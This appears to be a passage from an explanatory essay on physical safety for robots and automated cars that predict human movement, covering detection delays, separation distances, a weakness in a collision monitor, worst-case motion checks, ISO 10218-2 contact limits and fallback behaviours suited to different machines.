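A robot can detect that its prediction was wrong only after the person has done something unexpected, and the separation formula must include this delay. Suppose the robot in the first example takes 0.4 seconds to register two unexpected moves before it stops relying on its model. Its reaction time grows from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and the distance it needs grows from 1.19 to 2.23 metres. A robot that relied on this check for safety would need almost twice as much room as one that made no predictions. Faster computers help only a little. Lu and colleagues' software can update every 8 milliseconds, but the person still has to move far enough for the sensors to detect the unexpected movement.

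Tian and colleagues' monitor has a related weakness. While the other driver seems to be making room, the automated car may enter the full-size unsafe set. If that driver then changes their mind, the monitor goes back to using the full-size set, but the car is already inside it, where no manoeuvre is guaranteed to avoid a collision. The simulations did not test this directly, because the driver who ignored the automated car did so from the beginning, which gave the monitor time to respond. A driver who slows down, waits for the car to pull out and then accelerates would be a harder test.

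The safest solution is for the robot to check before each movement that it would still be able to stop if the person did the worst thing the safety case allows for. It then uses its predictions only to choose the most efficient of the movements that pass, as Bajrami and colleagues did when they chose among protective fields. This gives up some of the efficiency that prediction could offer, but a wrong prediction can then only make the robot lose time.

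Some tasks leave too little room for this, such as when a worker and a robot handle the same part. Engineers can then try to make contact harmless. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, recommends measures such as rounded edges and soft surfaces, and requires engineers to measure the forces in a collision. A slow arm that stays within the limits can touch a worker without injuring them, even if it failed to predict their movement. This approach won't work for a car or a robot that holds a blade.

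The fallback also has to suit the machine. Zheng and colleagues suggest reduced autonomy, a restricted working area, a more conservative controller or a request for human help. Requesting help raises the problem of takeover time again. Stopping is a good fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid may need another step to keep its balance, a quadcopter has to stay in the air until it can land, and a car that stops halfway into a roundabout may cause a crash. Designers of these machines have to show that the machine can always reach a safe place without hitting the person whose behaviour it has just failed to predict.
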